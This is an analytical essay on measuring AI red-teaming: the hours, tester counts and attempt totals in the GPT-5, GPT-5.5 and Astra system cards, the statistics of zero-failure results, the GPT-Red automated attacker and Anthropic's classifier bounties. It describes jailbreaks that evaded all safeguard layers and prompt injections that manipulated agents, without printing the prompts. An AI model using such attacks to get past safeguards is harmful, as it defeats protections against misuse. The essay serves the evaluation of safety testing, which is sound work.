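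This monitor matters a great deal to the GPT-5 results, since OpenAI also relies on it to discount the three dangerous reports from the API campaign. OpenAI didn't retest its monitoring models for GPT-5 because it had already tested the same models for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product. On a set of examples deliberately made harder than ordinary misuse, including jailbreaks that had fooled a previous version, the monitor caught 83.8% of the harmful content. The phrase "would have been blocked" refers to this one layer of protection, which sometimes fails.

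OpenAI gives neither a headcount nor hours for the arena. The campaign would have taken 473 hours at one minute per attempt, or about 4,700 hours, nearly all of the published total, at ten minutes. Either length is plausible, depending on whether an attempt means one prompt or a long conversation.

### A million conversations and one complete bypass

Microsoft's red team had more than 70 security and safety experts test several versions of gpt-5-thinking over several weeks. They also used PyRIT, Microsoft's automation tool, to generate almost a million adversarial conversations, the largest number in the card. That would be about 55,000 for each of the 18 areas of harm if they were spread evenly. The areas range from malware and weapons to emotional dependence on a chatbot.

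OpenAI doesn't give a success rate for these conversations, the number of failures, or how the conversations were divided between areas. It reports that Microsoft found the model strongly resisted generic jailbreaks that fit in one message. Attacks tailored to the model over several messages sometimes worked, but they took a lot of effort and generally led to moderate harm. Microsoft also found that the model needed to get better at recognising and responding to some situations in which a user seems distressed.

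It isn't clear how much the million conversations contributed to these findings. The 70 experts may have found the weaknesses by hand, with the automated conversations only confirming that simple attacks failed. Microsoft repeated the favourable verdict in its launch announcement, describing GPT-5 as having one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. This compares GPT-5 only with other OpenAI models, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in the verdict because it sells products built on OpenAI's models.

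The Microsoft team also makes the headline total harder to interpret. Seventy people working full time for two weeks would spend 5,600 hours, more than the entire 5,000-hour total. Either most of them spent only part of their time on GPT-5 or OpenAI left them out of the total. The card calls them internal experts, meaning Microsoft's own staff, but doesn't make clear whether they count among the external testers.

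UK AISI had the most serious result against the safeguards. It found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers worse, but the generation monitor flagged the output. Another jailbreak evaded every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still patching it when it wrote the card. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours this work took, although it later reported that UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 took six hours.

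According to the September post, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round of testing, and the two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to product fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies and more training for its classifiers. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the reports concerned GPT-5.

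UK AISI had help that real attackers would lack. OpenAI gave it internal policies, prototypes of the safeguards and the private reasoning of the monitoring models, and switched off account bans during testing. OpenAI argues that an ordinary user who tried to develop the complete bypass would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost the account. The argument is reasonable for a lone user with one account, but less reassuring for someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person.

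OpenAI says UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end, when finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. UK AISI welcomed the post and directed readers to it, so it presumably didn't object to this summary.

CAISI also tested GPT-5's safeguards, but OpenAI reports no result. *GPT-5s Are Alive* takes this to mean that CAISI found nothing useful. That may be wrong, since developers don't always publish testers' findings at release. In July, CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and described them publicly in September.

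### What the breakdown adds, and what is still missing

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this breakdown, because the 5,000-hour total alone would have hidden most of what matters. The breakdown shows that some testers compared two models while others looked for jailbreaks, that several separate campaigns covered biology, and that few of the reported jailbreaks were dangerous. OpenAI also names most of the organisations involved, so outsiders can compare its account with those organisations' own, such as FAR.AI's.

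Only 460 of the 5,000 hours, about 9%, can be tied to a particular campaign. Even that share is uncertain, because OpenAI refers to "our" red-teaming campaigns, which may or may not include FAR.AI's 80 hours. Without those hours, the share falls to under 8%. If the true total was 9,000 hours, the full 460 would be about 5%.

The headcount is almost as hard to reconstruct. The violence and API campaigns had 44 testers between them and Microsoft had 70, for a total of 114. That leaves nearly 290 people unaccounted for. Many of them may have taken part in Gray Swan's arena, and their expertise and the time they spent could differ greatly from a former intelligence officer's.

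Some people probably also worked on more than one campaign, since three campaigns needed testers with advanced scientific training and about half of the API group had worked on earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI doesn't say whether it counted such people once or several times. As with Astra, some of the experts may not have been red-teamers, since 19 scientists with PhDs only answered laboratory questions for comparison with the model. Nothing in the card suggests that they were the same 19 people who looked for jailbreaks.

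The hours are also hard to match to a version of the product. OpenAI sorts its campaigns into three groups: research before deployment, tests of the API's safeguards and tests inside ChatGPT, but it reports results mostly by topic or organisation. *GPT-5s Are Alive* points out the mismatch and asks OpenAI to reconcile the two lists. Some testers, including a minority in the biology comparison, used earlier versions of the model, and Microsoft tested several, so some findings may have been out of date by release.

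The biggest gap may be between the model red-teamers tested and the one most people used. GPT-5 is a system of several models and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI presents the external campaigns as tests of gpt-5-thinking, but a faster model called gpt-5-main answers most questions. In an automated test that combined known jailbreaks with requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking. Apart from the campaign on ChatGPT's connectors, which examined the wider system, red-teamers seem to have spent their hours mainly on gpt-5-thinking, the model that was harder to jailbreak.

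OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of advanced models increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, the methods and the resources available. Hours per campaign and the exact model version would fit on that list.

Testing continued after the total was published. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of the program's biological and chemical safety questions. Vetted researchers could begin on 16 September 2025, but they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. The public would therefore learn of anything they found that the original testers had missed only if OpenAI disclosed it.

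## What can be inferred from a number of prompts?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports almost a million adversarial conversations from Microsoft's red team but not how many ended in failure. If none did and conditions were ideal, that would be very strong evidence that failures are rare on prompts of that kind. Red-teaming seldom meets those conditions, so the evidence would usually be much weaker.

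### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt produces a failure, and suppose that *n* attempts are independent and all have this same chance. The probability of seeing no failures at all is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%.

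For a million conversations, the bound is three in a million, or 0.0003%. A service that handled a billion such prompts could still have up to 3,000 failures.

How much can be inferred from a number of prompts depends on what counts as an independent trial. In OpenAI's test of dots, 16,600 attack emails in 100 runs produced no successes. If every email was an independent trial, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.018% per email. If only the runs were independent, the test shows just that fewer than about 3% of runs would include a successful attack.

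The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles, because a result with no recorded failures is then more likely.

### A million conversations from 2,000 seeds

In automated red-teaming, a program varies human-written prompts called seeds. A hypothetical campaign has 2,000 seeds and generates 500 conversations from each, a million in total. Conversations from the same seed will tend to succeed or fail together. The correlation within a seed, written ρ, measures how strong this tendency is. It is 0 if outcomes from the same seed are no more alike than outcomes from different seeds, and 1 if all conversations from a seed have the same outcome. This example assumes that ρ is 0.1.

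Correlated results contain less information than independent ones. If each result has variance σ² and results from the same seed have correlation ρ, the average of *m* results from one seed has variance (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. With *m* = 500 and ρ = 0.1, it is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9. A million conversations are therefore equivalent to about 1,000,000/50.9 ≈ 19,600 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 0.015% instead of 0.0003%.

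To see why, suppose that a tenth of the variations succeed on a few weak seeds and none succeed on the others. The correlation is then about 0.1. With 500 variations per seed, the campaign would almost certainly expose any weak seed it included, so a result with no successes shows that at most about 3 in 2,000 seeds, or 0.15%, are weak. Since only a tenth of the variations on those seeds succeed, the overall failure rate is at most 0.015%.

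More variations on the same seeds hardly help, as the table shows for a correlation of 0.1.

| Seeds | Conversations per seed | Total conversations | Effective sample | Upper bound if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 500 | 1,000,000 | 19,600 | 0.015% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 19,800 | 0.015% |
| 20,000 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 169,000 | 0.0018% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

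With 2,000 seeds, the effective sample cannot exceed 20,000, however long the program runs. A developer that published the number of seeds alongside the number of conversations would therefore give readers a much better idea of the size of the test.

Readers would also need the correlation between results, which can't be estimated from a test in which no attack worked, because all the results are the same. The developer would have to estimate it from an older model on which some attacks worked. Even then, the correction is approximate, because successful attacks can cluster in different ways and still have the same correlation.

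A correlation of 0.1 may be optimistic. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a security benchmark in which an attacking program and a defending program, using an open model from OpenAI, fought 50 battles in each of 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three where they never succeeded. This spread implies a correlation within scenarios of very roughly 0.3 to 0.6. At 0.4, the 1,050 battles would provide about as much information as 51 independent ones. Someone who had tested only the three scenarios where attacks never succeeded would have seen 150 failures and put the upper bound on the success rate at 2%.

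### Attackers choose their prompts

A bound on the failure rate holds only for the kind of prompts that the test sampled. Attackers look for prompts that work rather than picking them at random from the developer's test. If one prompt in ten million gets past the safeguards, a random sample of a million has about a 90% chance of containing none, but an attacker needs to find only one and can then reuse or share it.

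In March 2026, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues warned in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that adaptive attacks, which respond to the defence they face, can easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show how much the choice of attacks can matter. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) reran attacks that people had written for Dziemian and colleagues' competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them; the one success recorded was a grading error. When OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenarios, Wallace and colleagues reported its success rate only as below 4%. The perfect score on the old attacks was no guarantee against new ones. The test with new attacks left out the protections around the model, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

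### From one attempt to many

A persistent attacker may be likely to succeed eventually even if the success rate per attempt is low. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. GPT-5's rate in Gray Swan's arena was 0.98%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 9% in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 99% in 500.

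These odds are rough because real attempts aren't independent. Attackers who learn from each refusal will succeed more often than the formula predicts, but repeating a request that the model always refuses won't help. The table shows three invented models with the same average success rate of 1% per attempt. Each percentage in the table is the share of harmful requests on which an attacker succeeds at least once.

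| Invented model | 1 attempt per request | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request works 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| A tenth of requests work 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A card that reported a million attempts and a 1% success rate would fit all three models, even though the first is weak everywhere and the last has a few specific weaknesses to fix.

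In the Astra card, OpenAI reports one jailbreak test in a way that would tell these models apart. Automated attackers held conversations with Astra and adapted to its answers. OpenAI counted Astra as successful over *n* attempts only if it avoided unsafe help in all of them, and plotted this defender success rate against *n*. Astra did better than earlier models. Readers can choose the number of attempts that fits the attacker they are worried about and see whether more attempts keep making a jailbreak more likely. OpenAI also didn't use these attackers to train Astra, which makes the result more convincing.

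This kind of curve is more useful than a total number of attempts, but it has limits. OpenAI tested the model without its production safeguards, which real attackers would also have to get past, and they might lose their accounts before using up the budget. The budget also needs a clear unit, since a long conversation that adapts at every turn takes much more work than a single prompt.

Gray Swan's results for Astra cover budgets of 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The smaller budgets matter because the single-attempt success rate can't be worked out from the 8.5% rate within 15 attempts. It would be about 0.6% if all the harmful behaviours in the test were equally easy to trigger, but 8.5% if some could be triggered on every attempt and the others never.

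The same card gives another prompt-injection result as an average per query. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect attacks, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If failures were spread evenly across queries, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once about 19% of the time, compared with 98% at the older rate. The improvement is large, but the per-query average alone can obscure the risk from repeated attempts.

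### Forecasting failures that a test didn't find

A small test can provide information about rare failures even when none occur. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that the model refuses once may work on the fiftieth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They measure this probability for every prompt in a test and use the highest values to forecast those in a larger set of prompts.

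The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts. A sample of 900 prompts shows roughly how dangerous a one-in-900 prompt is, and the extended line predicts how dangerous a one-in-90,000 prompt would be.

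Tests of the method on Claude models used prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk from 90,000 prompts, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In forecasts of the single most effective prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a developer too confident.

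Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. A smaller experiment that repeatedly sampled full answers also produced accurate forecasts.

Elicitation probabilities also allow a better estimate of total risk. If *n* prompts have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure. A developer that sampled 100 answers to each of 900 prompts could report 90,000 attempts, but the 900 separate probabilities would be much more informative.

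The forecasts assume that prompts after release resemble those in the test, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers. The method therefore helps with scale but doesn't solve the problem of attackers who choose their prompts. The forecasts are also sensitive to the ten prompts that happen to score highest. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to estimate very small elicitation probabilities, which could make the forecasts' inputs more accurate.

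### One competition, three success rates

Readers can learn much more from a count of attempts when the outcomes are also reported. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI held a public competition to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on 22 models in 44 scenarios, with over 62,000 successes. That is about 900 attempts per person and one success for every 29 attempts.

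The success rate works out to 3.4% per attempt, but the paper gives an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions. Every model also failed at least once on every type of harmful behaviour it faced, which gives a third rate of 100%. All three are correct, and a developer could choose whichever suited its argument.

The average also combines kinds of attack with very different success rates. Direct attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect prompt injections in 27.1%. The overall rate therefore depends on how often contestants tried each kind, as well as on how secure the models were.

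The success rate in the later competition run by Dziemian and colleagues also depends on whether chats or submissions count as attempts. The 464 participants held 271,588 chats and submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of chats or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues calculated success rates per chat, and reported a range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

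Attacks succeeded in 3.4% of attempts in the first competition and 3.2% in the second. The first competition's 12.7% figure wasn't calculated per attempt, so comparing it with the second's 3.2% would greatly exaggerate any improvement in the safety of AI agents. Even the per-attempt rates aren't properly comparable, because the later contest used other models and scenarios, allowed only indirect attacks, and usually required the attacker to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack.

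### When success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing and measure it accurately. They found that published studies often don't meet these conditions, sometimes because one method got more tries than another.

In one study, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method. However, the new method had 392 attempts per request, while the older one had a single attempt. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

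Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition can achieve by itself by sending each of 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, without a jailbreak and at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, the model gave at least one answer that was judged harmful, compared with 31% in an earlier study that sent each request once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but most of that jailbreak's apparent effect may have come from repetition.

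Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful. Several asked for ordinary information about adult websites or dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A harmless answer to a harmless question would still have added to the success rate.

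Graders can also create differences that don't exist. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real failures that the grader catches and FPR is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The reported rates could still be 46% and 60%. This would happen if the grader caught 76% of failures and wrongly flagged 16% of safe answers on one system, and 90% and 30% on the other.

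When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real failures. Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of attempts, and the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand. The reported failure rate would be about 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. Running a million attempts would reduce the sampling error but not this grading error.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they want to measure, check that the requests are harmful, and report the grader's accuracy separately for each system. They don't apply these standards to all red-teaming, because testers who are only looking for new problems can produce valuable examples without measuring a rate. But a developer that uses a success rate to claim that its new model is safer than its old one needs to meet them.

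### When a model writes the attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and several defender models train against each other. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting an agent to leak simulated private data, and may change only a limited part of what the defender reads. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules. The attacker earns a reward if its attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods. Wallace and colleagues report that the training used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

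OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post published alongside the research, reports that the resulting attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Part of this advantage came from trying out drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without that access and much better with it.

Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack it would not produce. It also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. A large number of GPT-Red attacks is therefore better evidence about prompt injection than about, say, help with biological weapons.

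An attempt is hard to define for an attacker like this. GPT-Red may query the defender many times before it submits anything. If its first 99 drafts fail and it submits only the hundredth, which works, the success rate is 1% of drafts or 100% of submissions. Wallace and colleagues use the share of test cases with at least one success in some experiments and the average success per attempt in others. In another test, GPT-Red tried many messages on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. A log of attacks on the real agent would have omitted most of the messages GPT-Red tried.

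The number of attempts also depends largely on how long OpenAI lets GPT-Red keep trying, since GPT-Red can write code that generates attacks. People still make important decisions, such as which goals to test, what the attacker may change and what counts as success, but these decisions barely affect the count. Ten scenarios with 100,000 attempts each and 10,000 scenarios with 100 attempts each both produce a million attempts, although the second test covers far more varied situations.

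Extra computing does find more failures. Wallace and colleagues found, in an experiment with another attacker model, that success rose with the number of queries, and rose faster when the attacker could refine its drafts than when it made separate tries. A count of automated attempts is therefore a reasonable measure of how extensively the software searched.

OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Since GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, this low rate may partly reflect familiarity with one attacker. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and types of task excluded from its training, including GPT-Red's strongest indirect attacks. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. The tests were deliberately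 hard, but they show how much a result can depend on which attacks the developer counts.

### The case for cheap attacks

Automated attacks are most useful for comparing models. OpenAI argues that human red-teaming takes too long to keep pace with new models and can't produce enough attacks for training. By contrast, a developer can easily rerun a stored attack to check whether an old weakness has returned, as OpenAI did with Astra. One class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red found worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

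OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before Astra's release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Such a comparison can be informative even if the attacks don't resemble those of real attackers. If both models face the same attacks with the same number of tries, and the grader is equally accurate on both, a difference in their scores reflects a difference between the models on those attacks. Large counts help here too. A developer needs about 23,500 independent attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level. At the $1.50 per attack that crowdworkers cost Anthropic in its early study, the attempts on both models would come to about $70,000.

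The comparison only works within one test, however. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare safety scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. Attack sets also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from the Astra card because recent models resisted nearly everything in them. A harder set allows comparison with older models only if OpenAI runs those models on it too, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

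## What do hours and tester numbers say about depth?

Hours and headcounts give some information about the testers, which a count of prompts leaves out. But they don't measure a test's depth, which is the chance that it would find a serious failure if the system had one.

A clean result is stronger evidence when the testing was deeper. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a universal jailbreak, and a campaign then finds none. If the campaign had a probability *d* of finding an existing one, the reader should now put the chance at (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). That is 47% if *d* is 10%, which is barely lower than before, and 9% if *d* is 90%. Readers can't tell what *d* is from a total of hours, so they have to judge it from other facts about the test.

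### Skill, incentives, time and access

The testers' skill can matter more than the volume of their work. Anthropic protects its models with constitutional classifiers, AI systems that detect and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version that testers in a bounty programme attacked with 569,000 queries. None of their jailbreaks worked on all eight target questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools, so the query count and the bounty result alone would have overstated its robustness.

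Incentives affect what testers look for. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first large bounty programme, in which an answer earned money once it contained half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Testers had little reason to go further, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers. Anthropic later raised the top prize from $15,000 to as much as $35,000, added a bonus for more detailed answers and paid less for jailbreaks that worked on only some of the questions.

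The time each person spends can matter as much as the total. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active testers worked about 4,720 hours, an average of 26 hours each. The only universal jailbreak against a later version of the classifiers took 100 hours to develop, by the finder's own account. If an attack requires one person to build up 100 hours of learning, 47 people who work 100 hours each have a fair chance of finding it, while 183 people who stop after 26 hours may have almost none, even though the total hours are about the same. Some of the 183 probably worked far longer than the average, but a total and a headcount don't show how many.

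Whether a result counts as a failure depends on what the testers had access to. In OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-5.5, persistent expert red-teamers could get the model itself to fail, but a separate classifier identified the jailbreaks that mattered most. The same hours of testing would therefore support both the claim that experts broke the model and the claim that its safeguards held.

Testers also need freedom to adapt. Anthropic told the testers in its first programme how the system worked. For most of the programme, they could also resubmit a jailbreak once after learning which of their answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues point out that a typical attacker would not get such feedback and would lack the expertise to judge the answers. An hour of testing in this programme was therefore probably more productive than an hour of an outsider's attempts. But the testers worked only with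 a chatbot and a preset list of questions, so even a very deep search would reveal little about other uses of the model.

### Six hours on GPT-5.5

Red-teaming can lose much of its value if the developer changes the system afterwards. UK AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI then made several changes to those safeguards. UK AISI couldn't verify that the final configuration was effective because the version it received had a configuration fault.

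The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI later changed. The final version might have resisted the same experts for weeks, or they might have needed only another hour to adapt their attack. The evidence doesn't show that anyone with six hours can break the released GPT-5.5, or that OpenAI fixed the problem.

OpenAI reports that the final version blocked the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other campaigns, but blocking known attacks is easier than withstanding a new search for jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't say whether the launch configuration blocked UK AISI's jailbreak.

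Even the six-hour figure is ambiguous, since it could mean one expert working for six hours or three people working for two hours each. It also leaves out earlier experience. UK AISI had been testing OpenAI's biological safeguards since May 2025, so its experts may well have started with a good idea of where to look.

OpenAI deserves credit for mentioning the configuration fault, since leaving it out would have made the card look better. It also discloses that SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, both slightly different from the model released on 23 April, and planned to repeat its evaluations on the released model.

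Developers can also deal with late changes by continuing to pay people to attack the product after release. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* invites researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in deployed systems that carry its stricter ASL-3 protections. These researchers spend their hours testing the version that users have, at least until Anthropic updates it.

### Anthropic's classifier tests

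Anthropic's tests are the best public material for comparing hours with results, because the company has repeatedly given testers the same goal, finding a universal jailbreak. The table shows two bounty programmes and a public demonstration.

| Test | System attacked | People and effort | Top prize | Standard for a universal jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, paper of January 2025 | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 183 active testers, about 4,720 hours | $15,000 | All ten questions, at half the detail of an unguarded model | None |
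| Public demonstration, February 2025 | A Claude model with classifiers | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours before anyone passed every level | $20,000 | One jailbreak for all eight levels | One, and one borderline |
| Bounty, paper of January 2026 | Production classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Testers not stated; about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts | $35,000 | All eight questions, at half the detail of an unguarded model | None |

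800 people applied to the first programme, and Anthropic invited 405 of them. Sharma and colleagues counted people as active if they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Counting everyone invited would have more than doubled the headcount without adding any testing.

Anthropic's research announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming over two months. This figure is cautious because 3,000 is below the 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours around the estimate of 4,720. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into fixed intervals and credited each tester with every interval in which they used the system. They then calibrated the result against testers' own reports, and warn that this may have made the estimate too high.

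Cunningham and colleagues used a similar method for the production system, with five-minute intervals. A single prompt therefore counts as five minutes, and time spent planning an attack on paper isn't counted. A script that runs overnight would presumably count as the whole night. The 198,000 attempts average 114 per hour, so software probably sent many of them. The 1,736 hours are an estimate of how long people or their programs were using the system, which isn't quite the same as human effort.

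The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the demonstration's 3,700 hours when a participant first passed all eight levels, within six days of the launch. According to Anthropic's Jan Leike, nobody had yet found one jailbreak that worked on every level, so the figure is not the time it took to find the universal jailbreak. HackerOne, which also ran the first bounty programme with Anthropic, gives the final results in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000: one used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline case, and two combined several jailbreaks. The $20,000 figure for the top prize comes from a newsletter item, *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*.

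Testers found no universal jailbreak in the first programme and one in the demonstration, but this difference may be due to chance. If the two systems were equally strong and universal jailbreaks turned up at random at a steady hourly rate, a single find in about 8,400 combined hours would have a 44% probability of falling in the demonstration. The probability would be somewhat higher if testing there continued long after the 3,700 hours.

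The systems may also have differed in strength. The prototype in the first programme refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe an improved version with far fewer false alarms, which the testers in the bounty programme had not attacked. Whenever a developer reports how many hours of testing its safeguards withstood, readers also need to know how often those safeguards refuse harmless requests, because a system that refused everything would withstand any number of hours.

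Later tests support this concern. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack an implementation of the same general design that refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and they found four universal jailbreaks. The table compares this design with three newer ones. A high-risk jailbreak is one that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| Classifier version | Model protected | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
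|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

The rates improve from top to bottom, but they rest on very few findings. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. This is suggestive evidence that the production version is stronger than the earlier design. The evidence that it is stronger than the two versions in between is very weak, because at their rate the same number of queries would produce one or none almost half the time.

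Before the two-stage and production tests, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and grading rubrics for practice, and changed the prizes. New questions can change the results substantially. In the first programme, more than 30 reports contained a successful answer to the easiest question, and only four to the hardest. The practice material and larger prizes should have made the later tests more demanding, which counts in the production version's favour. The new questions could have made those tests easier or harder.

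Together, the classifier tests show that universal jailbreaks for these systems are hard to find, even for motivated people who know what they are looking for, but they can't show that no such jailbreaks exist. They also don't support ranking the systems by hours, since the system with the fewest reported hours in the first table may well be the strongest.

### Time to the first serious failure

The time testers take to find a first serious failure is often more informative than the total time they spend. It partly reflects the strength of the system, and a developer can't improve it just by hiring more testers. If testing ends without a serious failure, the developer can still report the hours spent as a lower bound.

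The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses this measure to compare two leading systems released six months apart. The goal of both tests was to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. This took an expert ten minutes on the first system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours on the second, which required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

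Each of these times is a single measurement, so luck could explain part of the gap. In the simplest model, an expert has the same chance of success in every minute. If two systems are equally strong, the chance that one takes at least *r* times as long to break as the other is then 2/(*r* + 1). Luck would produce at least a twofold difference two times out of three, but at least a 42-fold difference, the ratio of seven hours to ten minutes, only about 5% of the time. The institute's comparison is reasonably good evidence of a real difference, especially since the second system wasn't vulnerable to such an easy attack.

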